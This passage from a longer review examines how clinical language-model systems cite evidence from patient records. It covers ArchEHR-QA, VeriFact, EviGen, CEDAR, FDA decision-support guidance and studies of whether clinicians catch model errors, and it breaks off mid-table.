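The ranking depends heavily on the answer key. DMIS Lab came first under preliminary labels, with the note and the questions as the reference text. It fell to 19th when the organisers corrected the labels and compared the answers with ones that clinicians had written. Its strict F1 for citations fell by only about six points, while its score for resemblance to the reference text fell from 48.8% to 15.4%. The citation scores are therefore more informative about evidence than the overall ranking. Soni and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but they had no time for clinicians to read the answers before publication.

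### The second round

*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the four tasks in the 2026 competition: rewriting the patient's question, finding the smallest set of sentences that answers it, writing the answer, and linking each sentence of a given answer to the sentences in the note that support it. In the linking task, a citation counts only if it is attached to the right part of the answer, which the 2025 scoring did not check.

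*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that placed third in finding evidence, with a strict F1 of 62.9%. The system uses GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It first writes several possible answers with citations, then checks whether the answers would lose their support if each sentence in the note were removed. The final selection contains the sentences marked essential in at least four of seven runs. This vote scored 3.2 points higher than the team's best single submission.

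They came fifth in the linking task, with an F1 of 79.8%. They report that leaderboard precision ranged from 82% to 88% and recall from 71% to 78%, so even a team with the best of both would have scored only about 83%.

The higher scores for linking make sense, because the model can use the given answer to work out which facts to look for. When a doctor asks an open question, the model has no answer to work from, so the evidence score of about 63% is closer to what she could expect. Neither score is a rate of false statements, because a sentence that the annotators left unmarked may still support the answer, as with billing codes.

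In their instructions for the linking task, Arvan and colleagues warn the model about four mistakes: citing background sentences, leaving out a citation when two claims share a source, citing a heading, and citing a sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence contains. The last problem has no simple solution. If a doctor concludes from three blood tests that a kidney is failing, the system can show all three tests, but the conclusion isn't in any of them.

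Hospitals that can't send records to an outside company can run models on their own computers. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports on systems that run on a single notebook computer, and *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* compares commercial models with ones that can run locally. Both worked with short excerpts. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025), which introduced the data, proposes extending the task to complete notes. That would be much closer to the radiologist's problem, which is difficult mostly because the right note is hard to find.

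### Checking every statement against the chart

Language models already write longer texts inside record systems. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) compared summaries of hospital stays written by a model built into the electronic record with summaries written by physicians. The model's summaries needed less editing to approach a quality standard and were at least as complete and concise, but they contained more invented statements. When a summary is fluent and complete, an editor has little reason to suspect any particular sentence.

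*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to find such statements. It splits a summary into statements, either whole sentences or claims with one fact each, and does the same with the patient's notes. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes, with their dates and types of note. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then decides whether the facts support the statement, don't support it or don't address it, and explains why.

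Unlike exact matching, VeriFact can detect a false claim made of words that appear in the notes. One summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The notes mentioned both the shock and the intubation but gave a procedure as the reason for intubating, and VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority usually decided the label. The table gives the results for summaries written by a language model.

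| | Sentences | Simple claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between clinicians | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| VeriFact's agreement with the final labels | 92.7% | 88.8% |

The two rows don't show that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, although Chung and colleagues suggest that it does. Errors by either clinician lower the agreement in the first row, while only VeriFact's errors lower the agreement in the second (if the final labels are right). Suppose there are only two possible answers, clinicians make errors independently, and each is right 92% of the time. They would then agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of the sentences. By the same calculation, 88.5% agreement on simple claims corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. VeriFact would thus be about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on simple claims. Its figures are also the best from many settings that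 the researchers tried on the same data.

The labels are least certain for statements that may be unsupported, which matter most. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement between clinicians was only 31% to 34%. When one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), so agreement would be about this low if usually only one clinician saw an error. High overall agreement mostly shows that VeriFact and the clinicians recognise supported statements, which made up most of the summaries.

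Agreement was lower for physician-written summaries, at about 79% even after the researchers merged "not supported" and "not addressed". The physicians knew things from other wards and bedside conversations that are not in MIMIC-III. A hospital that used VeriFact on its doctors' own notes would therefore get many warnings about true statements.

Splitting the text can also introduce errors. VeriFact's model took a sentence that listed several tests and several normal results and derived the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that models differ greatly at this step. Gemini produced highly relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

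VeriFact would have a good chance of catching two of the three false findings in the invented record, the mother's haemorrhage and the haematoma that the scan ruled out, because it compares meanings and can retrieve the complete statement. The warfarin would be harder to catch because VeriFact would need to retrieve the pharmacy note and give it more weight than the admission note. Chung and colleagues found that changing the order of the facts or the way the dates were shown made little difference to the results, which suggests that the model made little use of timing. They also warn that an error can remain in old notes after doctors have corrected it in newer ones, and VeriFact treats both the old and new notes as true.

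## Risk predictions that quote the record

VeriFact can mark a statement as unsupported because the chart should contain the evidence for it. But the chart of a two-year-old can't show whether a doctor will diagnose him with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) at age eight. The chart may contain facts that make the diagnosis more likely, and a system can quote them beside its prediction. A doctor who confirms every quotation knows that the facts are right, but still doesn't know whether the prediction is right.

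### Checking a fact and checking a forecast

A single patient's outcome doesn't show whether a predicted risk was right. If a model predicts that a child has a 30% risk of a disease and she stays healthy, the prediction may still have been right. To check it, researchers need many children with the same predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of them should fall ill. Researchers also check whether patients who had the outcome got higher predictions than those who didn't, usually with the area under the curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores 0.50.

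A doctor can't do either check at the bedside. She can judge whether a quoted fact is true and whether it raises or lowers the risk as stated, but she isn't trained to judge whether premature birth and a father with ADHD together mean a risk of 60% or 80%.

Quotations can reveal when a model's input already contained the answer it was supposed to predict. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, predicted type 2 diabetes from clinical notes and had to remove everything written after the diagnosis. The first diabetes code didn't reliably date the diagnosis, because doctors often mention the disease in their notes before anyone records a code. The code's date and the first explicit mention didn't match for about 25% of the diabetic patients at one hospital and 44% of those in MIMIC-IV. A model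 trained on the uncorrected notes could seem to predict diabetes that doctors had already diagnosed, but readers would notice the problem if it quoted "known type 2 diabetic" as its reason.

### A risk that adds up

*Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (2024) describes a model whose prediction a doctor can take apart. It is meant for diagnoses that doctors easily miss, often because information in the record doesn't reach them. A language model retrieves evidence from the notes, much as in the radiologists' study. The risk model then scores each piece of evidence separately and combines the scores. This is a neural additive model, in which a neural network calculates each contribution on its own and the prediction depends only on their sum:

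risk = σ(b + f(e₁) + f(e₂) + f(e₃))

Here e₁ to e₃ are three pieces of evidence, f is the network that scores them, b is a starting value, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in CAML. The table uses invented contributions for a patient who may have a brain haemorrhage.

| Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| Recent surgery at the back of the skull | +1.4 |
| Takes warfarin | +1.1 |
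| Normal head scan two days ago | −0.8 |
| Total | −1.3 |

A total of −1.3 gives a risk of 21%. Suppose the doctor then learns from the pharmacy note in the previous section that the patient stopped taking warfarin in January. She can subtract 1.1 to get −2.4, or a risk of 8%, which she couldn't do with attention weights.

The contributions are faithful in the sense that nothing else enters the sum. But the doctor can't see why the network gave warfarin 1.1 rather than 0.5, and she would need data on many patients to check that number.

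A drawback of scoring each piece separately is that warfarin adds 1.1 whether or not the patient has just had surgery, although the combination may be much more dangerous than the two separate scores indicate. If the language model puts both facts into one piece of evidence, as it did in a summary that a radiologist rated very useful, the network can score them together, but the doctor then can't subtract only the warfarin. A plain sum also counts the warfarin twice if two notes mention it, unless the program merges the two mentions.

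### How EviGen finds its factors

In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) let pieces of evidence interact and calculate each one's contribution afterwards. Their system predicts autism from a child's record up to the age of 18 months and ADHD from the record up to the age of three. These records average more than 100,000 tokens, too many for a doctor to read before an appointment. The system also predicts death within a year of leaving hospital.

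In the ADHD example, the model gives a boy a 0.84 probability of ADHD. The first factor, his family history, contributes +0.36 and has the quotation "Family history includes ADD / ADHD in his brother, father, and sister". The second, premature birth, contributes +0.28, and its quotation describes him as an "ex-32 weeker", meaning that he was born after 32 weeks of pregnancy. Each quotation comes with the number of its note and a sentence of reasoning that links it to ADHD.

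An ordinary search would need someone to list the risk factors in advance. EviGen instead learns what to search for from the outcomes of earlier patients:

1. The program cuts the notes into chunks of 200 tokens and turns each chunk, and each diagnosis code, into a vector.
2. It compares the average of these vectors with 12 "queries" (eight for the prediction of death), which are vectors that the model has learned. Only queries that are similar enough to the average become active for this patient, apart from one that is always on.
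3. Each active query retrieves the four most similar chunks or codes, and the model predicts the outcome from everything the queries retrieve.

The queries start random. During training, each query moves towards the chunks that improve the prediction, so it retrieves similar chunks in the next patient. This works without anyone marking evidence, but it also means that no one chooses what each query retrieves. In the task of predicting death, two of the eight queries were inactive for every test patient.

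Averaging the whole record could hide a rare clue, because one mention of premature birth among several hundred chunks hardly changes the average. The selection still helps overall. EviGen had an AUC of 0.704 for ADHD, compared with 0.669 for IRIS, an earlier system that keeps all its queries active.

After the model makes a prediction, integrated gradients calculates each retrieved chunk's contribution. It tracks how the model's output changes as the chunk's vector moves in small steps from a neutral starting point to its actual value. The contribution of +0.36 is not a rise of 36 percentage points, and a doctor can't subtract it as she could in the additive model.

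The contribution also belongs to the whole chunk, but a language model picks the words to quote from it and may pick a sentence that had little to do with the contribution. The instructions require the model's reasoning to agree with the contribution's sign, so if the contribution is positive, the model has to explain why the passage raises the risk. The sentence about how premature birth affects brain development therefore comes from the language model's general knowledge and doesn't describe how EviGen reached 0.84.

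### What the readable design does to accuracy

Li, Burre and colleagues compared EviGen with language models that were not trained on the outcomes, and with others trained on the same data as EviGen. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | Death within a year | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model without training | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the latest 32,000 tokens | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.560 |
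| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on search results | 0.864 | 0.689 | 0.647 |
| IRIS | 0.868 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| EviGen | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

The first row is a weak baseline because the untrained models included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, which are far behind the strongest models of 2026. The second row is a better test of what EviGen loses by reading only selected chunks. For deaths, where most records fit into 32,000 tokens, the model that reads everything is ahead by 0.010, which is within the margin of error. Half of the ADHD records are longer than 58,000 tokens, so the same model misses the earliest notes, which are the most likely to describe the birth, and does much worse.

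The selected chunks contain most of the useful information. EviGen predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.868 when it used only the five chunks with the highest contributions, compared with 0.661 when it used five chunks from an ordinary search. Four language models that played no part in the selection also did much better with EviGen's chunks, so the chunks are informative in themselves.

Even so, 0.84 may not be the right probability for the boy in the example. The researchers built a dataset in which 18% of the children later had an ADHD diagnosis. If 0.84 is correct for such a group, the same quoted evidence would justify only about 0.73 in a clinic where 10% of children go on to get the diagnosis. The model also predicts a diagnosis in the hospital's records, not the condition itself. A family with three affected members may be quicker to have a child assessed, which would be a second reason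 that family history predicts the diagnosis.

### What EviGen's quotation checks let through

A program checks that each quotation appears in the note it cites. Unlike the exact match in the previous section, it accepts a similarity of 90%, to allow for differences in spacing and punctuation. This is risky in medicine. If the note reads "There is no family history of ADHD." and the model quotes "There is family history of ADHD.", the quotation passes with a similarity of just over 90%. A wrong digit in a blood test would pass easily in a sentence of 50 characters.

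GPT-4o-mini wrote each explanation from the whole record, the results of an ordinary search, or EviGen's chunks. The table shows how often all five quotations in an explanation passed.

| Prediction | Whole record | Ordinary search | EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 24.9% | 34.3% | 72.9% |
| Autism | 18.7% | 58.3% | 75.2% |
| ADHD | 8.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Copying from a few short chunks is much easier than copying from a long record. Even so, about a quarter of EviGen's explanations had at least one bad quotation or citation. If these errors are independent, about 6% of individual quotations had an error.

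GPT-4o then checked whether the reasoning followed from the quotations and added no new facts. Between 61% and 68% of EviGen's explanations passed both checks. For ADHD, the ordinary search did better, at 69% compared with EviGen's 61%.

Another model marks doubtful steps for the doctor. In one example, the quotation describes a heart patient's changing weight, but the explanation adds "declining exercise tolerance", which isn't in the quotation, and the model marks it as a possible invention. The model was very good at finding errors that a language model had inserted at the researchers' request, but it did less well on naturally written explanations. When it ranked ten explanations for each of 300 patients, the ones it ranked last passed GPT-4o's check 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest.

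Seven medical students also rated EviGen's explanations for 20 patients. The average rating was 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for an ordinary explanation by a language model and 2.71 for the chunks and contributions without any text. On trust, EviGen and the ordinary explanation were nearly tied at 3.12 and 3.10. Six of the seven students preferred EviGen, though they found the ordinary explanation easier to use. The students couldn't see the records and had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine, so their ratings measure how much they liked each format.

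### CEDAR: values instead of phrases

Numbers in a table are easier to cite correctly than sentences in a long note. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used such a table for 2,489 young people with type 2 diabetes and 4,018 with type 1 at Texas Children's Hospital. Its system, CEDAR, uses the first 18 months of a patient's record to predict outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and whether the patient can manage without insulin.

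CEDAR uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any training on these patients. The program adds two or three sentences from medical guidelines to the record, and the model returns a probability, a list of the values it relied on, and its reasoning. Each line of the list gives a feature, a visit, a value, a direction and an importance. The program removes values that don't match the record and, in a second request, asks the model to review the list and revise the probability if necessary. It also repeats the original request three times with some randomness and averages the resulting probabilities with the reviewed one.

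| | Type 2 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions checked | 1,600 | 890 |
| Cited values | 47,803 | 22,443 |
| Values that didn't match | 4 | 0 |
| Predictions in the faithfulness tests | 70 | 40 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.08 | 0.05 |

CEDAR invented almost nothing, although the check is slightly less strict than it may appear. A cited value passes if it is within 0.5 or 5% of the true one, whichever is larger. For HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, the researchers count anything below 7% as good control. If the record gives 7.2% and CEDAR cites 6.8%, the citation passes even though only the cited value counts as good control.

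The record itself can also contain errors, so a value CEDAR cites can match the record and still be wrong. In four of 82 cases that Palacios and colleagues examined closely, CEDAR had based its reasoning on a physiologically impossible blood value. Another language model extracted the table's facts about the family's circumstances, such as food insecurity, from social workers' notes. If that model misread a note, CEDAR's citation would still match the table.

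### Thirty small reasons

The sufficiency of 0.95 means that the predicted probability changed by only 0.05 on average when CEDAR was given just the values it had cited. CEDAR cites nearly 30 values per prediction, so it still had a lot of information in this test.

The researchers use their own definition of comprehensiveness: the share of cited values that change the probability by at least 0.10 when removed one at a time. For type 2 diabetes, about two in 30 cited values meet that threshold. Removing one value can have little effect when related values provide similar information, just as repeated statements of a fact lower comprehensiveness in a discharge summary.

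The researchers' conclusion that no single value is decisive is a little too strong, because hiding only the value that CEDAR ranked highest changed the probability by 0.11 on average. Hiding the top ten changed it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. The cited values therefore do affect the prediction, but a doctor who wants to know what would change it has to find a few important lines in a list of 30.

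The wording of the list can also mislead her. CEDAR marks values as increasing or decreasing risk even when the outcome is a good one, such as managing without insulin. In that case, a value marked "increases risk" counts against the outcome. Palacios and colleagues recommend "supports outcome" and "opposes outcome" instead.

### True facts, wrong forecasts

CEDAR's AUC averaged 0.815 for type 2 diabetes, compared with 0.700 for standard statistical models and 0.656 for models that follow changes over time. For type 1, the figures were 0.756, 0.631 and 0.603. The comparison averages include some weak models. Against the best statistical model for each outcome, CEDAR led by 0.01 to 0.21 for type 2 but was slightly behind on two of the four type 1 outcomes. The difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty only for abnormal blood fats.

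CEDAR was about as accurate as a single request to the same language model without the list of citations, probably because CEDAR, like CAML, still reads the whole record.

To find out why CEDAR makes mistakes, the researchers examined 82 cases, about half of them errors. In 70 cases CEDAR cited the patient's previous state for the outcome being predicted, and in 64 of those it predicted that the state would continue. This is usually a sensible guess, but of the 33 errors they could assess this way, 28 involved patients whose state changed between 18 and 24 months.

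A doctor who checked the citations for such a patient would find them all correct. A record that shows no sign of a complication at 18 months supports a forecast of no complication, but the child may still develop it. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which patients would change, and it did little better with the full record than with the previous state alone, so better reasoning or more citations probably wouldn't have helped.

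They then gave CEDAR the actual rates at which patients change. Its probabilities became more accurate on average, but it identified only 31 of 277 changes, compared with 51 before. Patients who stay the same are so common that a system's average accuracy can improve even as it misses more of the patients who change, the ones a doctor would most like to hear about.

The probabilities can be far off even when every citation is right. Only 8.9% of the patients with type 2 diabetes had high blood pressure at 24 months, yet CEDAR typically gave probabilities of 0.60 to 0.72 to patients it wrongly predicted would have it. Adjusting the probabilities with data from other patients largely fixed this. Doctors could not have found the problem by checking citations, because finding it requires comparing many predictions with their outcomes.

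Palacios and colleagues also tested whether failed citations could flag unreliable predictions. They had CEDAR withhold the 20% of type 2 predictions with the largest share of failed citations. The AUC was 0.831 for the withheld predictions and 0.758 for the rest, so this method removed easier cases. Almost no citations failed, which made the ranking close to random. Withholding the 40% of predictions closest to a 50% risk worked much better, raising the AUC from 0.767 to 0.825.

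### Specialists who repeated the errors

Two specialists in childhood diabetes, who both co-wrote the study, read CEDAR's explanations for 63 type 2 cases. The sample was chosen to include many errors, 31 in all. The specialists saw the cited values and the reasoning, but not the probability, the outcome or the rest of the record. For each case, they rated how useful the explanation was and said which prediction it supported.

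The two specialists named CEDAR's prediction in 92.1% and 88.9% of cases, and rated the explanations 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5 on average. In 29 of CEDAR's 31 errors, at least one specialist named the same wrong prediction, and in 24 both did. Palacios and colleagues conclude that CEDAR's errors can't be detected from its explanations. They add that the specialists saw only the evidence CEDAR had cited, so doctors with the full record might not make the same errors.

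A clear explanation for a wrong forecast supports that forecast, so a specialist who names it has read the explanation correctly. The researchers didn't ask whether the specialists believed the forecast or would have made it themselves. The result shows that the explanations are easy to follow, but that this doesn't indicate whether the forecast is right. It is weaker evidence that a specialist looking for errors would have missed them.

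### Explanations that changed nothing

REVEAL, which Chaturvedi and colleagues developed in their work on type 2 diabetes, chooses explanations differently. Llama 3.1 8B reads a patient's notes and writes ten predictions, each with an explanation. A smaller model, trained on both correct and incorrect earlier predictions, scores all ten, and the system takes a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones.

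REVEAL had an AUC of 0.580 on the private hospital's patients and 0.531 on MIMIC-IV patients, which is close to guessing. A small language model trained to give only the answer reached 0.651 and 0.644. A network that builds a timeline of events from the notes did best, with 0.722 and 0.675, but it doesn't write explanations either. Llama 3.1 8B was already old in 2025, so these results show little about what current models can do.

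The researchers also tested the model that writes the explanations for general assumptions about diabetes, by giving it only a patient's race or gender and no notes. Some answers included the claim, attributed to the US public health agency CDC, that diabetes is more common among white Americans than in other groups, while others included the opposite claim. Comparing quotations with the record can't catch such a mistake, because the false statement is about the population and not the patient.

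In a small test, a senior endocrinologist read REVEAL's explanations and did not change any judgements. This may have been a good outcome, because the predictions were so weak. In CEDAR's review, by contrast, the specialists had only the explanation to judge from. A test with one doctor can't show whether better explanations would help. That would take experiments comparing clinicians' decisions with and without explanations.

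## Whether doctors catch errors when they are shown the evidence

US law relies on doctors to check software against its evidence. A program that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. This condition protects patients only if doctors who can see the evidence notice when the recommendation is wrong.

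### The legal test

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the exemption in guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as a heart monitor.
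2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health care professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends professionals to be able to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

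The fourth condition concerns the software's purpose. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) quotes the Act's wording, under which it must not be "the intent" that the professional relies primarily on the software's recommendations. A company can therefore meet the condition by designing its software so that doctors can review the recommendations, even if busy doctors seldom do.

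Systems that read reports and notes can meet the first two conditions. The FDA counts discharge summaries and radiologists' written reports as medical information, but software that analyses the scan or the pathology slide itself remains a device.

The third condition is harder to meet for a system that gives a single answer, because FDA does not count one specific diagnosis or instruction as a recommendation under the Act. But since January 2026, FDA has said it won't enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. EviGen similarly predicts death within a year of leaving hospital, so a product like it might qualify if doctors could review the basis for its predictions.

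FDA published the revised, nonbinding guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency did not ask for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. They also write that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, though it names "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a company might have to describe to doctors. FDA held a public briefing in March. According to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026), an official said that software built on a large language model can meet the fourth condition if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations well enough.

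### No time to check

The FDA does not accept a doctor's review as a safeguard when a decision is urgent, because of automation bias. It divides this bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt), and expects more of both when doctors have no time to consider other information. The reasoning is plausible, but the only source the FDA cites for it is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, which is weak support for a rule about hospitals.

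According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, FDA has moved the question of urgency from the third condition to the fourth without settling which decisions count as time-critical. In one of the agency's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth condition, but the official at the briefing said that other predictions about the next 24 hours might pass. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

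Ahsan and colleagues built their search system for emergency radiologists, a difficult case because they have very little time to check what it finds. The FDA treats software as a device if it uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. A system that only retrieved old notes would be further from giving an instruction, but its maker would still have to show that the radiologist had time to read them.

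### What a highlighted snippet would satisfy

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that companies tell doctors much more than which sentence supports an answer. Companies may use other methods as long as doctors can independently review the basis for the answer. The table compares some of FDA's recommendations with what a highlight can provide.

| What FDA recommends telling the doctor | Does a highlighted snippet provide it? |
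|---|---|
| Relevant facts about this patient | Yes, if the reader can see the whole sentence |
| Which information the software needs and uses | In part, because it shows one passage but not what else the software read |
| Whether expected information is missing or corrupted | No |
| How the developers built and tested the software, and on which patients | No |
| How well it performed in clinical studies | No |

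In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the decision is not urgent. FDA still counts it as a device because doctors can't tell which information it considers, whether it was tested on independent data from patients like theirs, or which "key variables" influenced its recommendation.

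If the company highlights "dense breast tissue" in the radiologist's report, the doctor learns one relevant fact, but she still can't judge whether the program works for her patients. She also doesn't know whether breast density is one of the key variables, because highlighted text can support a recommendation without having influenced it. So this part of FDA's test requires faithfulness, while the recommendation to show relevant facts about the patient requires only that the facts are true and relevant.

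A short snippet does fit another FDA recommendation, to put the most important information first and avoid overload. CEDAR's list of nearly 30 values per prediction would need some sorting to meet it.

FDA also says that companies may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. When asked at the briefing what evidence would be suitable, the official said that FDA has no specific recommendations but may request such tests if it doubts that a product qualifies. Companies have detailed advice on what to show doctors, but no standard for how many errors doctors should be able to catch.

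### Better decisions without catching errors

Studies of clinicians who use explanations measure five things: whether they like the explanation, whether they agree with it, how long they take, how often they decide correctly, and how often they notice that the model is wrong. A good result on one is weak evidence for the others. The physician who rated CAML's snippets and the radiologists who rated retrieved evidence judged its usefulness. CEDAR's specialists named the prediction that each explanation supported. None of these tests measured how many wrong outputs a clinician rejected.

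A doctor can make more correct decisions with a model's help and still catch none of its errors. Suppose a model labels 100 reports and gets 10 wrong, and a doctor working alone would get 15 wrong. The table shows three ways she might use the model, assuming she corrects each error she catches and makes a new error whenever she rejects a correct label.

| | Model's errors caught | Correct labels rejected | Correct decisions |
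|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the model | – | – | 85 |
| Accepts every label | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks the quotations well | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| Distrusts nearly everything | 9 | 14 | 85 |

If the doctor accepts every label, she makes five more correct decisions than before but catches no errors. If she distrusts nearly every label, she catches nine errors out of ten but makes no more correct decisions than before. For an experiment to be useful, researchers therefore need to use a model that is sometimes wrong and report both the errors clinicians catch and the correct answers they reject.

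### Clinicians who corrected labels and added less

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, ran such an experiment on clinical text. They recruited 18 people, whom they call clinicians, from nine US medical institutions, but 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students. Each spent about eight hours marking medical concepts in notes from MIMIC-III and linking them to entries in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 terms. This takes medical knowledge, for example to tell whether "dc" means discontinuing a drug or discharging a patient.

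In the first stage, the participants selected the words themselves. One group then got no proposed labels, another got ten from the program, and a third got the program's proposals after the researchers had removed the right label in a quarter of the less obvious cases. Participants could search the vocabulary if none of the proposed labels was right.

| | No proposals | Ordinary proposals | Weakened proposals |
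|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per label | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Concepts found and labelled correctly | 76% | 80% | 76% |
| The same, for concepts whose right label was missing only from the weakened proposals | 76% | 76% | 53% |

The group shown the weakened proposals matched the overall accuracy of the group without help in half the time. But it did much worse than people without help on the concepts whose correct label the researchers had removed. Overall accuracy barely reflects this because such cases were only about a tenth of the total.

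Participants still often searched for a better label when the program didn't offer the right one. They did so more than 80% of the time when the ordinary program had no right label, which tended to happen with harder terms, and 73% of the time when the researchers had removed a label that the program would normally have found. They had apparently learned which terms the program usually got right, and were more willing to accept a poor label for those terms. For "echo", a participant might accept "ultrasonography" without searching for "echocardiogram".

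Checking a program's work less carefully where it is usually right is sensible when its errors follow a pattern, but it makes people more likely to miss unusual errors. A pathologist who learns that a model nearly always reads tumour grade correctly will probably check the grade less carefully, and so miss the report in which the model gets it wrong.

The second stage was closer to evidence highlighting. The program had already drawn boxes around many of the concepts and labeled them, and participants could accept a box with one click. The boxes covered 76% of the concepts in the answer key, and 85% of their labels were right. One group also saw 21 boxes around text that should not have been boxed. The researchers took these from real mistakes by two existing programs.

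Levy and colleagues found that participants corrected wrong labels, but were slightly more hesitant to change or remove wrong boxes and added fewer boxes of their own. In surveys afterwards, participants said they had been thorough and did not mention any change in how they worked. Each group had only three to five people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The pattern makes sense because participants could compare a wrong label with the text in front of them, much as a doctor can compare "present" with a highlighted "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion". But nothing on the screen drew their attention to a concept the program had missed. In the FDA's terms, people using the boxes were fairly well protected against one error of commission, a wrong label, but more exposed to errors of omission.

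Misplaced trust and loss of initiative were both unrelated to how well participants had done the task before. The only participant who mentioned that suggestions might cause bias had the highest accuracy on the hardest labels in the first stage. This may mean that awareness helps, but one person is very little evidence.

Levy and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If people accept a model's mistakes and a hospital trains the next model on the result, that model will make the same mistakes with more confidence. Cancer registries that let staff correct a model's draft would run this risk, especially with findings the draft leaves out.

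### Faster screening for clinical trials

The main result for users of TrialGPT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, concerns time, which is easier to measure than error detection. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system uses GPT-4 to assess a trial's entry criteria one at a time. For each criterion, GPT-4 explains how the patient's note bears on it, cites the relevant sentences, and decides whether the patient meets it.

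Experts reviewed 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and found that 87.3% of TrialGPT's decisions were correct, close to the experts' own accuracy. In a user study, screening took 42.6% less time with the system. TrialGPT used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so its accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but it is still unclear what the saved time means.

A trial has many criteria, and one wrong answer can exclude a suitable patient. If a trial has ten criteria and errors are independent, a system that is right 87.3% of the time gets all ten right for only about 26% of patients. The person doing the screening therefore has many errors to correct. The citations are meant to save her time by letting her go straight to the cited sentence instead of reading the whole note, but she can save even more time by accepting the answer without reading the sentence. To judge whether a shorter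 screening time is an improvement, we also need to know how many wrong answers she accepted.

Citations also help more when the model finds something in the note than when it finds nothing. If a trial excludes patients who take warfarin and the model cites "takes warfarin 5 mg daily", the screener can check the exclusion in seconds. But if the model finds no mention of warfarin, she has to read the note to confirm that there is none.

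### Antidepressants and chest X-rays

Researchers have studied wrong advice more directly with other kinds of data. In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Some descriptions came with a recommendation, right or wrong, and with various explanations for it. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of expert psychopharmacologists.

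Seeing recommendations did not significantly improve clinicians' treatment choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly worse than with no recommendation. This is a concern for evidence highlighting, because a good snippet also gives a short, easily understood reason. But the explanations in this experiment gave reasons for choosing a treatment, and clinicians couldn't refute them by looking up a sentence in the patient's record.

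In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to judge whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using a chest X-ray and other information. They used a model deliberately biased to rely on irrelevant facts, for example by favouring pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its predictions were explained with heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

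Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the models changed this.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
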